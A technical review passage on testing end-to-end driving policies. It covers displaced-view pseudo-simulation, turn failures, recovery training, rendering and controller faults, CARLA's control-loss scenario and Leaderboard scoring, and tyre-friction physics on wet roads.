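Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, used Gaussian splatting to add displaced views to NAVSIM, the mostly open-loop benchmark from the first section. Building each scene takes one to two hours, but testing a policy is quick because they render all the views in advance.

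The policy first plans 4 seconds of driving from a real frame, and a simple model of the car follows the plan to its end. The policy then makes new plans from prepared views around the point that the human driver reached after 4 seconds. The views are 0.5 m apart across the road, up to 2 m to either side. Along the road they are 5 m apart and cover the range the car could have reached by braking or accelerating at up to 4 m/s². Each view has a heading within 20 degrees of the human driver's and comes with a motion history from a similar human drive. Cao and colleagues remove positions where the car would already be colliding, off the road, facing the wrong way or running a red light, which leaves about 12 views per scene.

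The final score is

s = s₁ · Σ wᵢ sᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₁ is the score of the first plan, sᵢ is the score of the plan from view i, and dᵢ is the distance between that view and the end of the first plan. The default σ² is 0.1, so with distances in metres the weights fall off quickly. If the first plan ends exactly at one of the views, a view 0.5 m to the side gets 29% as much weight, and one 1 m to the side gets less than 1%.

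The views 2 m away therefore count little toward the score of a policy whose first plan ends near the human's position. This makes sense for predicting ordinary driving, in which such a policy would rarely be 2 m out of place, but it makes the score a weak measure of recovery. To measure recovery, a tester could use the same views and report results separately for each displacement. Even then, the policy makes only one plan from each view and gets no new view from where that plan would take it.

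Cao and colleagues compared their score with closed-loop scores on nuPlan for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when they scored only a single plan (an R² of 0.8 compared with 0.7). The displaced views improved the agreement, although most of it was there without them. The method needs 13 plans per scene, while an 8-second closed-loop drive needs 80. Even with a quarter of the displaced views, the correlation stayed above 0.85.

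However, these 83 planners received the true positions of the road and the traffic instead of camera images. The correlation supports the choice of positions and weights, but it is not evidence that the rendered images are good enough. Cao and colleagues also do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

Camera policies do worse from the displaced views. DrivoR, the best camera policy on the public leaderboard in March 2026, scored 98.2 for staying on the drivable area in the first stage and 91.6 in the second. Its lane-keeping score fell from 94.8 to 56.0. Some of the drop in lane keeping is probably unavoidable, because a car that starts well off centre needs time to get back.

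### Why driving models fail simple turns

A policy can also drive continuously in a rebuilt scene, with the simulator rendering each image from the car's current position. *LaWanle* uses three such simulators, HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, and finds that leading models fail many ordinary turns. The problem may lie in detecting the turn, planning it, or correcting errors while making it.

Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23–41% of the turns had both passes and failures. The car's heading on the approach gave little indication of which runs would fail. Ten metres before the junction entry, four in five runs had a heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, and two in five of these still failed. The difference appeared inside the junction. The researchers paired failed and successful runs of the same turn, and by 5 m past the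 entry, the failed car's heading was further from the human driver's than the successful car's was in 82% of the pairs.

They then tested whether correcting the heading would help. On turns that a model had failed, they rotated each of its plans by the car's current heading error before the controller received it. The median rotation was less than 2 degrees, yet the car now completed 36 of the 71 failed turns without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angles in random directions, it completed only 3. Correcting the sideways error as well produced no additional successes.

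This suggests that on about half of these turns, the models planned the turn roughly right but didn't correct a small heading error strongly enough. The experiment can't show why, and its method wouldn't work as a fix on a real car, which has no recorded human path to measure its error against.

Training on more examples of correcting such errors can improve recovery but worsen undisturbed driving. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line as it approached junctions and inside them, where the pushes were up to 2 degrees and 0.875 m. They labelled the way back for 9,091 states reached within 1.5 seconds of a push. The retrained policy got much better at undoing pushes, but its pass rate on undisturbed HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower (95% interval 6 to 27) than that of a control policy trained without the new examples.

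The cause seems to have been that the policy learned to recover by following its navigation route, which was accurate during the recovery training. When the researchers shifted the route sideways by 1.75 m, the retrained policy moved its plan by 38% of that shift, and the control policy by 17%. In Odyssey, the supplied route often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original policy had driven cleanly, the retrained policy managed only 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

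Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with routes they had deliberately shifted. The new policy relied on the route no more than the control did and still handled 21 of 27 pushes, but it managed only 6 of the 12 turns with Odyssey's own route. Two versions of this training raised the Odyssey pass rate by 8 and 9 points over the policies they started from, but no version was measurably better on any simulator than a control trained for equally long. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run, so a small benefit is still possible.

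### What the human log can teach off the human's path

The policy in these experiments is an adapted version of openpilot. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lao Siji* how they trained it and which parts of the training mattered. They kept openpilot's image-processing network fixed and trained 5% of the parameters. The policy drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled the states the policy reached, as in DAgger.

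The label is a smooth path back to the lane that removes the sideways and heading errors in 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, whichever is the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration below 4 m/s². If none of the three times works, or if the car is more than 5 m or 60 degrees off, the program gives no label, so the policy gets no training in recovering from the worst states.

Over 433 AlpaSim scenes, the average score rose from 0.77 after training on recordings alone to 0.91 after practice in simulation. A score of 1 means the car kept up reasonable progress without crashing or leaving the road. Leaving the labelled states out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Leaving out recorded scenes seen from viewpoints shifted by up to 1 m and a few degrees lowered it by 0.063. The researchers used the same 433 scenes to develop the method, so the scores themselves are probably somewhat optimistic.

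For those displaced recordings, the correct answer was what the human driver did next. A human recording can therefore teach a policy to recover when the car is close to where the human was at that moment. Human recordings worked much less well for states the policy had reached by its own driving. When Gao and colleagues used the human's path or speed as the correct answer in those states, neither measurably improved the score, and each variant added between 3 and 18 scenes in which the policy caused a collision or left the road.

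They explain that the recording describes a different situation, because by then the policy's car may be in another place at another time, surrounded by traffic that the human met earlier or later. If the human braked for a crossing car, that braking is the wrong example for a policy that arrives two seconds after the car has gone. Copying the human's stops exactly didn't help either, because when the policy's car stops on time but sets off late, the recorded car behind hits it.

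The labelling program uses the recording only to find how far from the lane's centre the human drove, up to 0.5 m. comma.ai's method uses more of the recording, since its labels lead back to where the human ended up. But Goff and colleagues tested only steering, and in the cars on the road a conventional system controlled the speed. Neither group has shown that a recording can teach a displaced car when to brake. In *Lao Siji*, the policy caused front collisions in 15 of the 433 scenes both before and after it practised in simulation.

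### Telling a policy's failure from a rendering fault

When a policy fails from a displaced position, a poorly rendered image may be the cause. Researchers can check this by rendering the scene from the original camera positions and comparing the policy's plans from those images with its plans from the real ones. Cao and colleagues did this with LTF, a camera policy trained only on real images. They also measured how well LTF's internal map of the road and vehicles matched the true one.

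| Images | Accuracy of internal map | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, recorded position | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Rendered, recorded position | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Rendered, displaced position | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Rendering made the internal map clearly less accurate but hardly changed the planning score. With displacement, map accuracy stayed almost the same, but the planning score was 17 points lower. Cao and colleagues conclude that the displacement caused most of this drop. This is a good comparison because the true map is available for any position, even where no real photograph exists.

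Some doubt remains, because an average over the whole map could hide a smeared lane marking directly in front of the car. The displaced views also show the scene 4 seconds later, with different traffic, so some of the situations may simply be harder. Cao and colleagues compared rendered images directly with real ones only at positions along the recorded path.

Gao and colleagues also compared real and rendered images at recorded positions. On 14 turns, the model garage planned wrongly in 4 of 182 frames with one kind of image and in 5 of 182 with the other. Like the similar check above, this is weak evidence about images further from the path. *LaWanle* provides better evidence by measuring how far the car was from the human path when it first planned wrongly. In failed turns, the median distance at that point was 0.23–0.52 m, depending on the simulator. On successful turns, the car's median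 distance from the path was 0.81–0.86 m. If poor rendering caused most failures, they should start far from the recorded path, where the images are worst, but they started closer to it than the cars usually were on successful turns.

A simulator's controller can cause errors, as its images can. In *Lao Siji*, Gao and colleagues found that when they passed the policy's plans directly to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes. If a plan required more braking than the car could manage, the controller steered to follow it. When a set of rules adjusted the speed first, the car never spun. The policy was the same in both cases, so anyone who looked only at the raw result would have blamed it for spins that the controller caused. In Odyssey, replacing the controller with one like AlpaSim's made the policy fail 6 of 12 turns it had previously driven cleanly.

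A displaced start can also be misleading if the policy's recent history doesn't match it, as would happen in Kieto's protocol. On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues feed the policy 2 seconds of driving at the offset position before they release the car. Starts with this history matched the result of a full drive in 10 of 12 cases, compared with 7 to 9 of 12 without it. On Odyssey, starting at the turn matched the full drive in only 9 of 12 cases, so they used no displaced starts there.

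Testing in more than one simulator helps to expose faults of all these kinds. Some models in *LaWanle* had a home simulator, which their developers had used for training or for reported results. These models passed an average of 64% of turns in their home simulator and 36% in the other two. One model, for example, passed 68% in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim. With differences this large, a pass rate from one simulator measures the policy and simulator together, and may be a poor measure of the policy alone.

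The most direct check is to drive the same street for real. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a real drive on a 450 m residential street in Munich with drives in a CARLA copy of the street and in the same copy with camera images from Gaussian splatting. To test recovery this way, testers would also have to start the real car off-centre, which should be possible at low speed on a closed street. If the policy failed only with the splatted images, the rendering would be the likely cause, whereas failure in all three settings would probably be due to the policy itself.

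## Disturbed steering and throttle, and the CARLA control-loss scenario

A displaced start disturbs the car once, before the policy takes over. A tester can also disturb the car while the policy drives, by changing the policy's steering or throttle commands before they take effect. For example, the policy might command straight-ahead steering, but the front wheels turn 2 degrees to the left.

Disturbing the steering or throttle avoids two of the problems with displaced starts. The car drives to its off-path position, so the policy's recent history matches the car's position, unlike in Kieto's protocol. And if the simulator renders its own world, as CARLA does, the camera images are as good off the path as on it. But the tester no longer chooses the displacement. How far the car moves depends on its speed, how long the disturbance lasts and how soon the policy reacts, so two policies facing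 the same disturbance usually have to recover from different states.

### A steering bias and steering noise of the same size

While the tyres grip, a car's yaw rate is roughly

yaw rate = (v / L) · tan δ

where v is the speed, L is the wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and δ is the steering angle. At 10 m/s and with a wheelbase of 2.8 m, 2 degrees of extra steering turns the car by about 7.1 degrees a second. If the tester holds this bias for 0.5 seconds and the policy doesn't react, the car's heading changes by about 3.6 degrees. By then the car is 16 cm off its path and moving further away at 0.62 m/s.

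Now suppose the tester draws a fresh steering error 20 times a second, from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. In half a second the car gets ten errors. Each typically turns it by about 0.36 degrees, but some go left and some go right, so they partly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

0.36° × √10 ≈ 1.1°

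The sideways displacement is typically about 6 cm. The two disturbances differ more in their effects the longer they last. After 2 seconds without correction, the bias would have turned the car by 14 degrees and the noise by about 2.3 degrees.

The reader therefore needs to know how often the steering error changes, as well as how large it is, to judge how hard a test was. Steering noise of 2 degrees typically turns the car by only 0.5 degrees in half a second if the tester draws a new error 100 times a second, but by 1.6 degrees if the tester draws one 10 times a second.

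Speed matters even more. The table shows how the half-second, 2-degree bias affects the same car at three speeds, assuming the tyres grip and the policy doesn't react.

| Speed | Change of heading | Distance off the path after 0.5 s | Sideways speed after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | 1.4° | 2.5 cm | 0.10 m/s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 3.6° | 16 cm | 0.62 m/s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 7.1° | 62 cm | 2.5 m/s |

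At 4 m/s, a car in the middle of its lane would need more than 8 seconds to reach the lane line. At 20 m/s, it would get there within about a tenth of a second of the bias ending. The same disturbance is therefore a far easier test for a policy that drives slowly.

A policy doesn't have to know about a bias to resist it. It only has to notice that the car has moved and steer back. But a simple controller leaves an error if the bias persists. Take one that looks at a point on the path 5 m ahead and steers one degree for every degree that this point lies to the side. Under a constant 2 degree bias, the car settles where the controller's steering exactly cancels the bias, which happens when the point ahead is 2 degrees off to the side. The car then runs parallel to its path at a distance of

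5 m × tan 2° ≈ 17 cm

The 17 cm offset is well within Kieto's limit of 0.5 m, so the car would count as recovered while the fault was still present. Many driving systems use a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, whose integral term keeps growing for as long as an error lasts and would eventually remove the offset. Zero-mean noise leaves no lasting offset, but the car keeps wandering around its path.

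Disturbed throttle changes the car's speed but doesn't push it sideways by itself. The change in speed matters on a bend or behind another car. On a bend with a radius of 50 m, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² at 10 m/s, and 2.9 m/s² if extra throttle takes it to 12 m/s. Throttle noise can also introduce an unintended bias. CARLA accepts throttle values from 0 to 1, so when the policy is coasting at 0, the simulator has to cut off negative errors, and only positive ones reach the engine. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the coasting car gets an average throttle of 0.04.

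### Noise in the demonstrations and faults in the test

Researchers first used command noise mainly to improve training data. *End-to-End Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to drive from camera images and instructions such as "turn left at the next junction". While an expert recorded demonstrations, the researchers occasionally added a steering error that rose steadily to a peak and then fell back to zero. The car drifted off as it might under a poorly trained policy, and the expert steered it back. The network was trained on the expert's steering and not on the added error, so it learned to recover from the drift without learning to imitate the error. A version trained without the noise did markedly worse.

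That error is much more like a bias than fresh noise, because it keeps pushing in one direction. A triangular pulse that peaks at 2 degrees and lasts 0.5 seconds turns the car in the example by about 1.8 degrees, half as much as the constant bias and clearly more than the noise.

It is not obvious how large the errors should be. If they are too small, the demonstrations stay close to the usual path, and if they are too large, the expert spends its time recovering from states the policy would never reach. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) proposed a rule in *DART*, short for "disturbances for augmenting robot trajectories". They train a policy on a first batch of demonstrations, measure how far its actions differ from the expert's, and add noise of that size while recording the next batch. For steering alone, the variance of the noise is

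σ² = (1/T) Σ (aₜ − aₜ*)²

where aₜ is the policy's steering at moment t, aₜ* is the expert's, and T is the number of moments compared. The expert thus practises with errors about as large as the policy's own.

DART has much the same purpose as DAgger, but the half-trained policy never has to drive. On a simulated walking humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies DAgger put in control received 80% less reward than the expert. In a real car, the larger drop could mean a crash and the smaller one just an uncomfortable ride.

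For driving, however, matching the size of the errors may not be enough. DART draws a new error at every step, while a policy's own errors often go in the same direction for many steps. In the turns that Gao and colleagues studied, the models kept correcting their heading too weakly. Such errors act as a bias, and in the example above a bias turned the car about three times as far in half a second as noise of the same size. Demonstrations recorded with DART may therefore stay closer to the expert's path than the policy will.

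The same technique becomes a test when the disturbance is applied while the trained policy is driving. Canevaro and colleagues, for example, added noise to both steering and acceleration when they compared DriveMLP with Diffusion Planner. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018), a fault-injection tool built around CARLA, covers a wider range of faults. Fault injection is an old practice in computer engineering, in which testers deliberately break one part of a system and observe how the rest behaves. AVFI can corrupt the sensor data, alter values in the computer's hardware or the network's weights, and delay or drop messages between the parts. It then records how many drives the car completes and how many violations it commits.

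A policy that passes a test with steering noise could still weave from side to side when its commands are delayed. At 10 m/s, a command that arrives 0.3 seconds late takes effect 3 m further down the road. The correction may have been right when the policy made it, but by then the car has moved, and the policy may overcorrect.

Another advantage of faults is that testers can match them to real failures. A constant bias resembles misaligned steering, and a frozen command resembles a jammed actuator. CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019) also lets users simulate some mechanical faults by disabling a wheel's steering or changing how far it turns while the simulation runs. They can also change the tyres' friction, which simulates a slippery road more directly than disturbed commands do.

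### The crash type behind the scenario

The best-known test of this kind for learned policies is part of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in which policies drive set routes through CARLA and face difficult traffic situations. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists "control loss without previous action" as the first of these situations. The car loses control because of bad road conditions and must return to its original lane.

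The name comes from *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007), which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published in April 2007. The report sorts police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 scenarios by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash. It covers about 5.9 million crashes, each involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van or pickup truck.

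Control loss without prior vehicle action accounted for 529,000 of these crashes, or 8.9%. Only crashes into a stopped vehicle ahead were more common, at 16.4%. Control loss ranked first in harm, with 13.2% of the economic cost and 17.3% of the functional years lost. Functional years lost include both years of life lost in fatal crashes and years of lost capacity after injuries. Of the people involved in control-loss crashes, 2.7% suffered serious or worse injuries, compared with about 1% in all light-vehicle crashes.

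"Without prior action" means that the vehicle was simply following the road when it lost control, and was not braking, accelerating, turning, changing lanes or doing anything similar. It does not mean that the driver failed to react. Najm and colleagues count control loss during those maneuvers separately, as control loss with prior action, which made up another 1.7% of crashes.

In the typical crash, the vehicle is going straight on a rural road in bad weather, with a speed limit of at least 55 mph (89 km/h). It loses control because the road is wet or slippery, and it runs off the road. The vehicle was on a curve in 42% of the crashes, and nearly nine in ten crashes involved no other vehicle.

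These figures are a good reason to test for loss of control, but they count only crashes, so they leave out drivers who slid and recovered. They also describe human drivers, and speeding and young drivers were over-represented. The data predate the American requirement that new cars have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a spin, so the share may well have fallen since. NHTSA still treats control loss as a major crash type. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* lists it among nine groups that together cover 94% of fatal crashes involving light vehicles.

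### What CARLA does to the car

CARLA's control-loss scenario has changed over the years, which matters when comparing results. Its code is part of ScenarioRunner, the program that sets up traffic situations in CARLA. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) worked out from this code what each scenario did in Leaderboard 1.0. They found that the control-loss scenario puts three areas of road damage 14, 48 and 74 m ahead of the car. Their description mentions no change to the steering, throttle or tyres.

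ScenarioRunner 0.9.15 added noise to the car's controls in the control-loss scenario. CARLA's release notes describe the change as "Added actual noise to the ego's control (currently only during routes)", where "ego" means the car under test. The word "actual" suggests that the versions just before 0.9.15 passed the policy's commands to the car unchanged. If so, the scenario in Leaderboard 1.0 put debris on the road but did not disturb the policy's control of the car.

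The same release introduced scenarios for Town12 and Town13, two of the maps made for Leaderboard 2.0, so the noise almost certainly belongs to that version of the competition. The noise applies only when the scenario runs as part of a route, as in the Leaderboard. ScenarioRunner can also run the control-loss scenario by itself, but then it includes the debris without the noise.

Neither the release notes nor CARLA's descriptions of the scenario state how large the noise is, how long it lasts, or whether its mean is zero. The mean matters because, as the example above showed, a bias can be several times as hard to handle as noise of the same size. To judge how hard the test is, a user has to find these values in the code of the exact version in use. The steering values then have to be converted to angles, because CARLA's steering commands run from −1 to 1 and the angle they produce depends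 on how far the particular car's wheels can turn.

The test starts when the car reaches a trigger position on the route. According to Li and colleagues, it ends when the car leaves the scenario's area or stays blocked for some time, and the simulator then resets whatever it had changed. The test can therefore end without the car being back in its lane.

The gaps between the three damage areas are 34 m and 26 m. A car at 10 m/s covers them in 3.4 and 2.6 seconds, less than the 5 seconds that Kieto's protocol allows for one recovery. If each area disturbs the car, the car may reach the second while still recovering from the first. At 4 m/s, it takes 8.5 and 6.5 seconds to cover the gaps.

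That speed is realistic for these policies. Li and colleagues let four learned driving systems accelerate on an empty motorway and found that Transfuser never exceeded 4 m/s, InterFuser 5 m/s, and MILE and LMDrive 6.5 m/s. They warn that driving this slowly can hide faults that would appear at higher speeds. NHTSA's typical control-loss crash happens on a road with a speed limit of about 25 m/s. At a quarter of that speed or less, even a real disturbance to the steering would hardly move the car before the policy had time to respond.

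Speeds are higher in Leaderboard 2.0, where some roads have a limit of 120 km/h. In *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, Zimmerlin (2024) adapted the existing TransFuser++ system to these roads and raised its top target speed from 8 to 20 m/s. A steering bias of 2 degrees for half a second, as in the table of speeds above, would put the car about 10 cm off its path at 8 m/s and 62 cm off at 20 m/s.

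An earlier release of ScenarioRunner, 0.9.10, removed the default randomness from the control-loss scenario. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a policy trained on the scenario can meet the same arrangement again in the test. If the noise always starts where debris lies on the road, a network could also learn to slow down when it sees debris, which would improve its result without making it any better at getting back to its lane.

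A bigger problem is that command noise is a poor substitute for a slippery road, because the tyres still grip. When the simulator adds 2 degrees to the steering, the policy can cancel the error completely by steering 2 degrees the other way. CARLA's scenario is named after control loss, a very common crash type, but the added error is closer to a mechanical fault, which the NHTSA typology classes separately as vehicle failure. Vehicle failure accounted for only 0.7% of crashes, and 62% of these were due to tyres.

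### Whether the car has to return to its lane

According to CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, the control-loss scenario checks whether the vehicle has regained control and corrected its course. The list doesn't define either condition, and it sets no maximum distance from the lane's centre, heading error or recovery time.

The Leaderboard's score doesn't include such a check. For each route, the driving score is

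driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car has driven. In Leaderboard 2.0, the infraction score starts at 1, and the program multiplies it by a penalty factor for each violation. Zimmerlin lists the factors:

| Violation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.6 |
| Hitting a fixed object, such as a guardrail | 0.65 |
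| Running a red light | 0.7 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.7 |
| Staying blocked in a scenario for four minutes | 0.7 |
| Driving much slower than the traffic | 0.7 to 1 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.8 |

None of these factors penalizes failing to return to the lane. If the noise pushes the car into an empty neighbouring lane and it stays there for 50 m, no factor applies. If the car leaves the road entirely, as vehicles typically did in the crashes that gave the scenario its name, the distance it covers there doesn't count toward route completion. But the routes in Leaderboard 2.0 are about 10 km long, so a car that drives 20 m along the verge and then comes back loses 0.2 of its 100 points.

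A failed recovery therefore lowers the score substantially only if the car hits something or cannot continue, which may depend on what is next to the road. Two policies could respond to the noise in exactly the same way and get very different scores because one was driving beside a field and the other beside a guardrail.

Li and colleagues make the related criticism that the Leaderboard's score can penalize a policy for a crash no driver could have prevented. They sort the scenarios by whether a safe response is guaranteed to exist, and they put control loss among those where a crash may be unavoidable. The score treats a crash in such a scenario like any other.

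CARLA's disturbance is probably mild enough for a car to recover from. PDM-lite, a rule-based driver that receives the true state of the simulated world, can solve all 38 scenarios of Leaderboard 2.0, including control loss. As Zimmerlin describes it, PDM-lite has no special method for regaining control. It plans a path and uses a PID controller to steer toward a point on that path 2.4 to 10.5 m ahead, depending on speed. If ordinary path following is enough, the scenario doesn't require skill at handling a sliding car.

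It can still be hard for a learned policy, which has to work out from its sensors where the lane is. Three of the four systems that Li and colleagues tested output a path for a PID controller to follow, and the fourth, MILE, outputs steering and acceleration directly. Even with a controller, the policy still has to plan the path back to the correct position in the lane. Zimmerlin's version of TransFuser++, for example, outputs ten points, starting about 2.5 m in front of the car's centre. If the car has drifted half a metre to the left and the network places these points straight ahead of it, parallel to the lane, the controller will follow them and the car will stay half a metre too far left.

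This network also cannot detect interference with its commands, because it receives only the current sensor readings and speed, with no record of its previous commands. It therefore handles a disturbed car like any car in an unusual position, which displaced training examples prepare it for. Zimmerlin altered the sensor inputs during training so that the model would learn to correct its course.

Developers can also train a policy on recordings of PDM-lite driving through the control-loss scenario. The noise pushes the expert off its path and the recording shows how it returns, as in the work of Codevilla and colleagues. But the policy would then be trained and tested on the same disturbance, as ChauffeurNet was.

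### What the driving score hides

Entries to the Leaderboard are ranked by driving score, and this single number makes it nearly impossible to tell how a policy dealt with control loss. Control loss is one of 38 scenarios in Leaderboard 2.0. Suppose a policy finishes a route after hitting two vehicles and one fixed object. Its score is

100 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 23.4

The score is the same whether the car hit the fixed object after losing control or while squeezing past a building site.

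Because the penalties multiply, the number of points a failure takes off also depends on the rest of the drive. Hitting a guardrail takes 35 points from a policy that has made no other mistake, but only 7 from one that would otherwise score 20. Zimmerlin notes that the best scores had reached nearly 80 on the older version of the leaderboard, but scores fell back into single digits when Leaderboard 2.0 replaced it. With scores that low, a policy that always failed to recover and one that always succeeded could differ by two or three points.

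Some policies may not have reached the scenario. Zimmerlin showed that the scoring rule rewards stopping early, because each further kilometre brings more penalties. For example, a policy that incurs one penalty of 0.7 per kilometre on a 10 km route scores about 2.8 if it finishes. It scores about 10.3 if it stops after 2.8 km, before meeting any of the situations on the remaining 7.2 km.

CARLA confirmed that participants had been using this strategy and changed the infraction score in version 2.1, starting in March 2025. Scores are generally higher under the new rule, and CARLA advises against comparing them with those from 2.0. The routes and scenarios are the same, so a count of how often a policy got through control loss would still be comparable across the two versions, which is another reason to publish these counts.

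Bench2Drive, a benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes this easier. It builds on Leaderboard 2.0 but replaces the long routes with 220 short ones of about 150 m, five for each of 44 scenarios, including control loss. Each route has a single scenario, so a failure on a control-loss route is unlikely to have another cause. The overall success rate can still obscure such failures, because failing all five control-loss routes lowers it by only 2.3 percentage points. A route counts as a success if the car reaches the end in time without a violation, so a policy can pass without returning promptly to its lane.

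Five routes are also too few for a precise estimate. If a policy passes four of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%. If it passes all five, the interval still extends down to 48%.

Testers need to repeat each route, although repeats are of limited help because they don't add new roads. Li and colleagues found that CARLA can give different results from identical starts. In five runs of one test, InterFuser merged safely onto a main road three times, and the approaching car hit it twice. InterFuser always gives the same output for the same sensor data, so the variation came from the simulator. Testers who add random command noise therefore can't tell from a single failed run whether the noise caused the failure. They have to drive the same route several times with the noise and several times without it, and record the cross-track error and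 heading error after each disturbance as well as the final score.

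## Wet and slippery roads simulated through tyre grip

To test a policy on a slippery road, the tester has to lower the friction coefficient, because noise in the steering commands doesn't change the tyres' grip. With less grip, the car can no longer follow some paths that it could follow on a dry road.

### Slippery roads in crash data

*Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, uses police reports from 16 American states. It covers 78,607 crashes in which a single car ran off the road, crossed the centre line or did something similar. Of these crashes, 26% happened on wet roads and another 10% on ice or snow.

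These shares mean little without knowing how much traffic drives on such roads. PARTS's comparison group of cars hit from behind by another car gives a rough measure of this, since those crashes depend little on how the struck car was driven.

| Road surface | Single-car road departures | Cars struck from behind | Departures per 100 struck cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 49,578 | 620,752 | 8 |
| Wet | 20,749 | 103,812 | 20 |
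| Ice, frost, snow or slush | 8,002 | 9,219 | 87 |

By this measure, road departures are 2.5 times as common on wet roads as on dry ones, and about 11 times as common on ice or snow. The real differences may be larger, because slippery roads also cause rear-end collisions, which inflates the comparison group. But rain and snow also make it harder to see, so not all of the increase is due to lost grip.

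The same data suggest that automatic emergency braking helps less on ice. On dry roads, 20.6% of cars that hit the car in front had the system, compared with 38.2% of cars struck from behind. On ice, the figures were much closer, at 30.5% and 36.0%. PARTS says reduced traction or sensor problems may be the reason, but warns that the share of cars with the system also varies by region.

NHTSA also funds track tests of cars that steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision. In *Assessment in Specific SAE Level 2-equipped Vehicle Crash-imminent Scenarios*, Kefauver (2026) reports that lane or road departures accounted for 57% of vehicles that lost control in fatal American crashes from 2016 to 2021, and 65% in non-fatal ones. The project therefore chose departures as one of its three crash types and listed wet roads as a test factor. However, all the test results in the presentation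 concern rear-end situations.

### How a tyre produces force

A rolling tyre produces sideways force when it points in a slightly different direction from the one in which it moves. The angle between these directions is the tyre's slip angle. As Ilie, Cabral and Givigi explain in *Race to Recovery* (2026), the force first rises in proportion to the slip angle, then peaks near the friction limit, and then falls as the tyre begins to slide. Engineers often describe this curve with the Pacejka tyre model, which in a simple form is

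F = D · sin(C · arctan(B · α))

Here α is the slip angle in radians, D is the largest force the tyre can produce (the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre), and B and C determine the shape of the curve. With B = 12 and C = 1.5, for example, a slip angle of 1 degree produces 30% of the largest force and 2 degrees produces 56%. Going from 4 to 8 degrees only raises it from 87% to 100%, and by 20 degrees it has fallen to 91%. A controller that always steers further when the car runs wide will therefore reduce the force from the front tyres once they are past the peak.

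Braking uses the same grip as cornering. The two forces together can't exceed the friction limit:

√(Fx² + Fy²) ≤ μ · Fz

Fx is the force along the tyre's direction, Fy is the sideways force, μ is the friction coefficient and Fz is the load. Engineers call this limit the friction circle because a plot of the allowed combinations of Fx and Fy is a circle. A tyre that uses 86% of its grip for cornering still has 51% available for braking, but one that uses all of it for cornering can't brake without losing sideways force.

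### Wet roads and hydroplaning

On a wet road, the rubber still touches the surface but grips it less. In hydroplaning, the tyre can't push the water away fast enough and rides up onto it, so steering and braking have almost no effect. Whether this happens depends on the depth of the water, the car's speed, the tread and the texture of the road.

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving simulator that calculates friction from the type of road and the depth of water. For ordinary asphalt at 50 km/h, the coefficient is 1.1 on a dry road, 0.96 under 0.3 mm of water and 0.86 under 0.5 mm. At 1 mm it is 0.001, the lowest value the simulator allows, and a car would need almost 10 km to stop. A real car with good tread probably wouldn't lose all its grip at that speed in a millimetre of water. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the friction model against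 measured braking or cornering forces.

SceneFactory also calculates the coefficient once, for 50 km/h, and uses that value at every speed. A driver who hits standing water can regain grip by slowing down, but a car in this simulator can't. A fixed low coefficient therefore models ice reasonably well but hydroplaning poorly.

### A curve and an emergency stop with half the grip

On a level road, a car can accelerate in any direction at up to about μg, where g is 9.81 m/s². To follow a curve of radius R at speed v, it needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R. Its highest speed on the curve and its shortest stopping distance are therefore

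v = √(μgR) and d = v² / (2μg)

| Friction coefficient | Highest speed on a curve of 50 m radius | Stopping distance from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (a dry road) | 19.8 m/s | 25 m |
| 0.4 (a very slippery wet road) | 14.0 m/s | 51 m |

Halving the grip doubles the stopping distance, not counting reaction time, but lowers the highest cornering speed by only 29%.

If a policy plans to drive through this curve at 16 m/s, the car needs 5.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which the tyres can easily supply at a friction coefficient of 0.8. At 0.4 they can supply only 3.9 m/s², and the tightest curve the car can follow at that speed has a radius of 65 m. If the car starts in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its side crosses the outer line after about 19 m, or 1.2 seconds. No tracking controller can keep it on the planned path at the planned speed, because the tyres can't produce enough force. Braking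 in the curve uses grip that the car needs for turning, so at first it runs even wider. But on the straight before the curve, the car needs only about 8 m to slow from 16 to 14 m/s.

### Where the failure starts

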